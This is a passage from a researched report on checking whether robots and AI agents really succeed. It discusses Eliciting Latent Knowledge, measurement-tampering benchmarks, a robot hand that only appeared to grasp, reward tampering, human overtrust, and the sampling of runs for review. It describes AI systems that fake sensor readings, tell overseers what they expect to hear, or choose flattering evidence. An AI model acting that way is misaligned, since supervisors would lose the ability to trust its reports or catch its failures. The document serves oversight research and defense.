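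Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras and other sensors is sensible, but they do not want to rely on it, because an AI that can make sufficiently complex plans might find one that misleads every sensor. They also consider it dangerous to depend on adding sensors faster than an AI can find ways around them.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes asking the AI what happened instead of relying on the camera. To predict what a camera will show after someone has interfered with it, the prediction model must in some sense represent the interference. The researchers would therefore train an added component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on simple cases where people know the answer and hope that it also answers honestly in complicated ones.

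The difficulty is that two different reporters would give the same answers in training:

| Reporter | How it answers | Simple case | Undetectable theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | Translates what the prediction model represents about the vault | Correct | "No, the diamond is gone" |
| Human simulator | Works out what a person would believe after watching the video | Correct | "Yes, the diamond is there" |

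Training on correct answers cannot distinguish the two. If the people who supply the answers sometimes make mistakes, training will favor the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes. An AI's honest answers about easy jobs therefore give a supervisor only limited evidence that it will answer honestly about jobs nobody can check.

A follow-up, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, proposes a different test. The diamond normally appears on camera because it is still in the vault. When the model again predicts that the diamond will appear on camera, software would check whether it does so for this normal reason or another one.

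The article suggests testing the idea in a simple simulated world. A diamond sits on a plate that measures weight, in view of two cameras that detect only color. A robot can push rocks around before a thief arrives. All three sensors would give the right readings if diamond-colored rocks stood in front of the cameras and a rock of the right weight lay on the plate. Agreement among the three sensors is therefore weak evidence if the machine being checked can produce the right reading on each one separately.

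The center had no adequate definition of an "explanation" when it published the proposal, and it saw a good chance that finding explanations for a model's behavior would be impossible.

### Detecting measurement tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) provides four collections of text examples for testing ways to detect measurement tampering, in which an AI manipulates several measurements so that a task appears to have succeeded when it has not. Each example has several measurements and a hidden correct answer. In one collection, short programs add objects to a simulated vault or remove them, and three measurements test for a diamond's shine, hardness and name.

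Each collection has a trusted part, where the measurements are always right, and an untrusted part, where they may all wrongly indicate success. A detector has to tell real successes from false ones without seeing the correct answers for the untrusted part.

One method uses failed tampering. If two measurements indicate success and the third does not, something like tampering may have been tried and failed. The researchers train a small classifier to recognize such cases from a language model's internal state, then apply it to cases where all the measurements agree.

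| What the detector has to judge | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether the diamond is still in the simulated vault | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Whether an AI in a story really meets its profit target | Three methods beat the baselines but remained far from the ceiling |
| Whether a text meets a stated condition | Two methods beat the baselines |
| Whether a computer program is correct | The simple baselines did better than the new methods |

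The ceiling is the performance of a detector trained on the correct answers. According to the paper's text, no method came close to this ceiling for the vault, but according to its summary table, four did.

The experiments did not involve a robot or an AI that had learned to tamper. The researchers created the false measurements themselves, and they call the vault examples their least realistic. Still, their method suggests that when a physical machine's sensors disagree, supervisors should keep the record and investigate it instead of averaging the readings. The disagreement may reveal a problem that is hidden in other runs.

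### What recent research adds

*AI Deception* (2025), a survey, counts the 2017 hand as an example of deception because developers may take a high score as proof that a robot has learned its task. Its definition of deception depends on the false belief that results, so it covers behavior that merely exploits a camera angle. The survey treats reward tampering, in which a system tries to change its own reward or the criteria for evaluating it, as a separate and possibly more dangerous form.

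Newer robot experiments mostly concern AI judges. In the experiment described earlier, a physical arm trained against a judge learned to open the wrong drawer more often, which is a recent counterpart of the grasping illusion. The camera showed the wrong drawer clearly, so the weakness was in the judge, not the camera's view.

In their 2026 survey, Wan and colleagues found that researchers validate checkers in three ways. They compare a checker's verdicts with human labels, measure how well robots trained on the checker perform, or search for behavior that the checker scores wrongly. Searching is the most relevant here because ordinary recordings may contain no examples of the behavior that training would produce.

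None of these works documents a physical robot deliberately interfering with its own sensors. The grasping illusion shows that training can accidentally produce misleading evidence. The reasons to prepare for deliberate interference come mainly from theory and from tests with text.

### Comparing the defenses

| Defense | Ordinary faults | Outside interference | Misleading behavior by the machine |
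|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors the AI does not control | Helps if they fail for different reasons | Helps if the attacker cannot reach them | Stops the AI from editing data, but the robot can still block or touch a sensor |
| Authenticated cameras | Little help | Reveals altered or replayed pictures | Helps only if the AI could otherwise alter the pictures |
| Varied viewpoints | Helps with blocked views and single faulty cameras | Little help if all the cameras share a compromised network | Strong against tricks learned for one view, weaker if the AI can predict the views |
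| Unannounced physical inspection | Works for the jobs inspected | Works for the jobs inspected | Works for the jobs inspected |

A sensor that the AI does not control should have its own power supply, clock and recorder, and the AI should have no way to switch it off or write to its record. The sensor should also be out of the robot's reach, because data security does not prevent a robot from leaning on a scale or blocking a camera's view.

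An authenticated camera signs each picture with a secret key. If the signature also covers the time and a fresh random number from the checker, an old picture will not pass as a new one. Someone can also place a small screen in the scene that shows a random pattern, which should then appear in the video. This form of watermarking works with existing cameras and can reveal false footage even if an attacker has stolen the camera's key. *Totems*, by Ma and colleagues, describes a related method of placing known objects in a scene so that a recipient can check whether their appearance is consistent with the rest of the picture.

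None of this would have exposed the hand that only appeared to grasp, because every picture of it was genuine and a signature would have confirmed that.

A second camera at the side would have shown the gap between the hand and the object. Extra views are more useful if supervisors choose the camera positions at random after the robot has finished, because the robot cannot then adapt to them.

Physical inspection is the only one of these defenses that works against all three problems, because a person who picks up the mouse or measures the part does not need the machine's sensors. But it is slow and covers few jobs. If 20 of a robot's success reports are false, inspectors who check a random 5% of all its success reports have a 64% chance of finding at least one false report (1 − 0.95²⁰). With 45 false reports, the chance is 90%. The jobs to inspect have to be selected outside the machine's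 software, and the machine should not have access to the selection until the work is finished.

Inspection can also make cheaper checks more trustworthy. A current monitor compares every new print with reference recordings, and inspectors can verify those recordings by breaking open a few printed parts. A small number of inspections can therefore support a check on thousands of parts. This works only while the monitor still responds to the faults that matter, so inspectors need to keep opening a few of the parts it passes.

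## How much a human reader can check

People who review robots' reports sometimes accept failed runs and reject successful ones, as rules and AI judges do, but people can review far fewer runs. At five minutes per run, one reader can get through about 70 in a six-hour day, while a fleet of robots may produce thousands. How well human review works therefore depends on how many runs the reader checks and what share of the failures among them the reader notices.

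### Overtrust in robots

Overtrust means relying on a machine more than its performance justifies. In the best-known experiment, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had volunteers follow a robot to a meeting room, then set off a smoke alarm with artificial smoke. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, the robot first went into the wrong room for some of the 42 volunteers, while for others it stopped and an experimenter said it was broken. During the alarm, the robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had come in through, and the volunteers followed it despite its earlier mistakes. They questioned the robot only when it also made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some followed it toward a dark room blocked by furniture.

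The volunteers had to decide quickly, and the researchers suggest that the robot may have seemed like an authority. In simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often a reader at a desk would accept a false report.

Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, studied a calmer situation by showing 176 people a video in which a healthcare robot tells its user to take medication at 4 p.m., although the user remembers 5 p.m. In the user's place, 113 said they would follow the robot and 53 said they would follow the user's memory. Half the participants saw a version in which the robot explained itself and cited its records. Of these, 35% thought the most likely cause of the disagreement was that someone had changed the robot's information, compared with 5% of the others.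 Yet 52 of the 88 who saw the explanation chose the robot's time, compared with 61 of the 88 who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants could not find out which time was right, so the study measured whether they deferred to the robot, not whether they could detect its errors.

Trust in a robot can also recover after a failure. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026), people watched videos of a robot and then bet on either the robot or a coin toss. Successful runs restored the robot's perceived reliability. That is reasonable if the successes are real, but false reports of success could presumably rebuild trust in the same way.

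### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount contradictory information. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the system did not flag. A supervisor commits an error of commission by wrongly believing that the mouse is on the stand because the agent reported it, and an error of omission by overlooking a cup that the robot knocked over because the report omits it.

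When a system is more accurate, its remaining errors can be harder to catch. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people searched images for targets with the help of boxes from a mock AI model. As the boxes became more accurate, people did better overall, but they also accepted more of the boxes that marked something other than a target.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and no evidence in four others. Those four all had experts doing tasks from their own field, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result.

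People can also rely on a system too little. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) describes an earlier test in which people steering a simulated ship followed a collision-avoidance aid 71% of the time, although it was right 87% of the time. When the researchers explained the aid's rules beforehand, people followed it more and steered more safely. The aid's method had also changed, so the explanation may not account for all of the improvement. People's trust in the aid was only weakly related to how often they followed it, so a trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for watching what supervisors do.

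### Watching for failures without a warning

*Attune* (2026) explains that remote robot operators either watch camera feeds continuously or respond to alerts. Those who watch seem to react mainly to visible trouble. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated robot exploring tunnels and could intervene once per mission. Novices intervened early, when the robot stalled or came close to an obstacle. More experienced people waited until it was closer to getting really stuck, though the most experienced group had only five people. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people watching robots learn also tended to take over when progress slowed. A robot that puts the wrong object on the stand without hesitating doesn't show signs of trouble like stalling or slowing down.

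*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested failures that came without a warning. In a driving simulator, 48 people supervised a partly automated car that failed to respond to six hazards. Some drivers had an augmented-reality display that showed boxes around detected objects, the car's planned path, or both. The car's only hint of a failure was a missing box or a path that ran through a pedestrian.

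The published counts cover 218 of the 288 events, and drivers failed to take over in 32 of those 218, or about 15%. They did worse at night and when something initially hid the hazard. The two displays that included the planned path raised trust scores by 16 and 21 points, against an overall average of 46. No display had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. The researchers found an indirect benefit, because drivers with a display rated their awareness of the situation higher, and drivers with higher ratings took over more often. But the drivers gave these ratings after each event, when they knew how it had ended.

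Real supervisors would probably miss more failures than these drivers, who had practiced with a silent failure and then met six more in about half an hour. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes how more automation generally improves routine performance but makes people worse at monitoring for failures and responding to them. The half-hour drive was also too short to show how fatigue affects someone over an eight-hour shift.

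### Confidence without detection

The closest study of how people handle an agent's finished work comes from software. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functions.

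Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks (39%). In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better sign of success than confidence. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on the others, though fixing a defect takes time. Self-rated advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

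A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a hidden defect came immediately after a task whose tests had failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so that rate is uncertain.

### Do explanations help people reject errors?

Explanations often make people accept more of an AI's advice without making them better at rejecting bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct AI advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People corrected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is not a significant difference.

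*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, one participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held two. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

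In *Robots That Make Sense*, Rotsidis, Theodorou and Wortham (2019) tested a phone app that shows a robot's current goals next to the robot on screen. Among 45 participants, those with the app rated the robot as more alive, lively and friendly than those without it. The study did not measure whether participants could spot the robot's mistakes.

Some explanations help. *Trusting the Tool* summarizes research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. In one of the three studies in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people given explanations agreed most often with correct predictions and recovered most often from wrong ones. In another, explanations raised confidence without improving accuracy. The reader's experience with AI also matters. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change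 Your Mind?* (2025), text explanations misled people without AI experience in 73.3% of the relevant cases and people with experience in 36.9%. Bar charts misled the experienced group more often than text did, at 59.0%.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on the wrong ones. In a robot's report, "I moved above the stand and opened the gripper" is a plausible explanation that a reader can't test, but a link to the last camera frame takes seconds to open and may show the mouse still in the gripper.

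*AI Knows Best?* (2025), however, describes earlier research in which misleading visual cues persuaded people more than errors in text did. People were more likely to question the AI when its visual and written explanations conflicted. Software that merges its sources into one consistent picture would hide such conflicts from the reader.

### How many runs to check

Suppose a share *p* of accepted runs are false successes and a reader notices a share *d* of those inspected. If someone picks *n* runs at random from a large number, the chance of finding at least one false success is

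1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ.

To make this 95%, *n* has to be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *pd*). With *p* = 2%:

| Share of inspected false successes that the reader notices | Random checks needed |
|---|---|
| All | 149 |
| Half | 299 |
| 39%, the rate for defects in the programming study | 379 |

Navasardyan and colleagues note that researchers typically compare robot policies on 20 to 30 real trials. At this rate of false successes, a reader who checked 30 trials and made no mistakes would still have only a 45% chance of finding one.

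What a clean result shows also depends on how many false successes the reader catches. If a reader who catches all of them finds none in 149 checks, a false success rate of 2% or more is unlikely. If the reader catches only half, the same result makes only rates of about 4% or more unlikely. Spot checks also leave most errors in place. If 200 of 10,000 accepted runs are false successes, a perfect reader who checks 149 runs will find about three of them.

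Rare failures are harder to notice, so *d* may fall along with *p*. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T that appeared in one picture out of ten. Mixing in extra pictures that contained a T, with feedback after each answer, improved detection in the ordinary pictures. In a second experiment with two possible targets, the benefit depended on how often each target appeared in the extra pictures. Airports use a similar method, projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

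A robot's supervisors could mix recordings of known failures into the ones a reader checks, which would also let them estimate *d*, the share of failures the reader catches. If the reader catches 30 of 50 planted failures, *d* is about 0.6 and 249 checks are needed. This estimate holds only for failures like the planted ones, and the supervisors must keep the planted recordings out of the robot's real record.

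### Why the AI should not choose the checks

The formula assumes that every accepted run is equally likely to be picked. Suppose the AI instead offers 149 runs with an especially clear final picture, and only 0.2% of such runs are false successes. The chance that a perfect reader finds a false success then drops from 95% to 26%. If the AI offers only genuine successes, the chance is zero.

Even without any intention to deceive, an agent that picks the runs it rated least certain for human review will leave out failures it wrongly classified as successes with high confidence. Its suggestions can still be useful as extra checks, but they cannot replace a random sample drawn outside its control.

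### Which runs to review

The invented example below compares three ways to choose which runs a reader inspects. Of 10,000 accepted runs, 200 are false successes. A second source, such as a scale under the stand, contradicts 60% of the false reports and, by mistake, 5% of the true ones. In 500 of the runs the robot handles a dangerous chemical, and false successes are as common in these as in the rest. The reader notices half of the false successes they inspect.

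| Method | Runs reviewed | False successes among them | Expected number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 149 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Review when sources disagree | 610 | 120 | 60 |
| Review of every high-consequence run | 500 | 10 | 5 |

Reviewing the runs where the two sources disagree finds about ten times as many errors per review as the other methods. But the reader misses 80 false successes this way, because both sources record them as successes. The reader can estimate how common such errors are only by checking a random sample that includes runs where the sources agree.

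A robot can also request human review. Wan and colleagues describe systems that call a person when the situation is unfamiliar or failure seems likely, within a limit on the person's time. The robot in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) learned to send alerts when it was unlikely to recover alone and a person could probably help, and it made more progress per alert. This saves people's attention, but a robot that mistakes a failure for a success won't alert anyone to it.

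Reviewing every high-consequence action makes sense even if it finds few errors, because a missed error could do serious harm. The review has to come before anything depends on the result. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a software agent that wrote an access check with its logic reversed, blocking the people it should have admitted. More than 170 applications had gone out with the flaw before anyone noticed, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. In other incidents, agents took consequential actions without pausing for approval, or faster than anyone could react.

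Approving a robot's action beforehand covers only the plan, so someone still has to check the outcome. Approval can also become a habit. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, some people described approving an agent's commands without examining them.

### A report that a person can use

A useful report puts the claim next to the evidence that could disprove it. The table does this for the earlier trace of the robot and the mouse, and adds an invented reading from a scale.

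| Part of the report | Example | Tests with people |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and requirements | Claim: mouse placed. Required: on the stand and released | Partly tested by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues with a browser agent: faster error finding, no meaningful gain in accuracy |
| Evidence | Links to the last camera frame and the gripper readings | Tested with written AI answers: sources helped people reject wrong ones |
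| Measured or inferred | Measured: fingers still 58 mm apart. Inferred from the command: mouse released | Untested; similar labels helped an AI agent |
| Disagreements | The agent reports a placement, but the scale reads zero | Tested with written AI answers: visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones |
| Unknown | What happened after the recording ended at 14.5 seconds | Untested |

The report should list disagreements and unknowns at the top, where a hurried reader will see them. A single confidence score can't replace that list. In a second experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, showing the ship aid's confidence had no benefit, and *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* cites research in which such scores adjusted people's trust without improving their decisions.

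The evidence supports some of these parts separately, mostly in work with text and software, but it doesn't show that they work together for robots. Researchers could test the whole design by giving people true and false robot reports, half in this format and half as ordinary summaries, and counting how many false reports they reject and true reports they accept.
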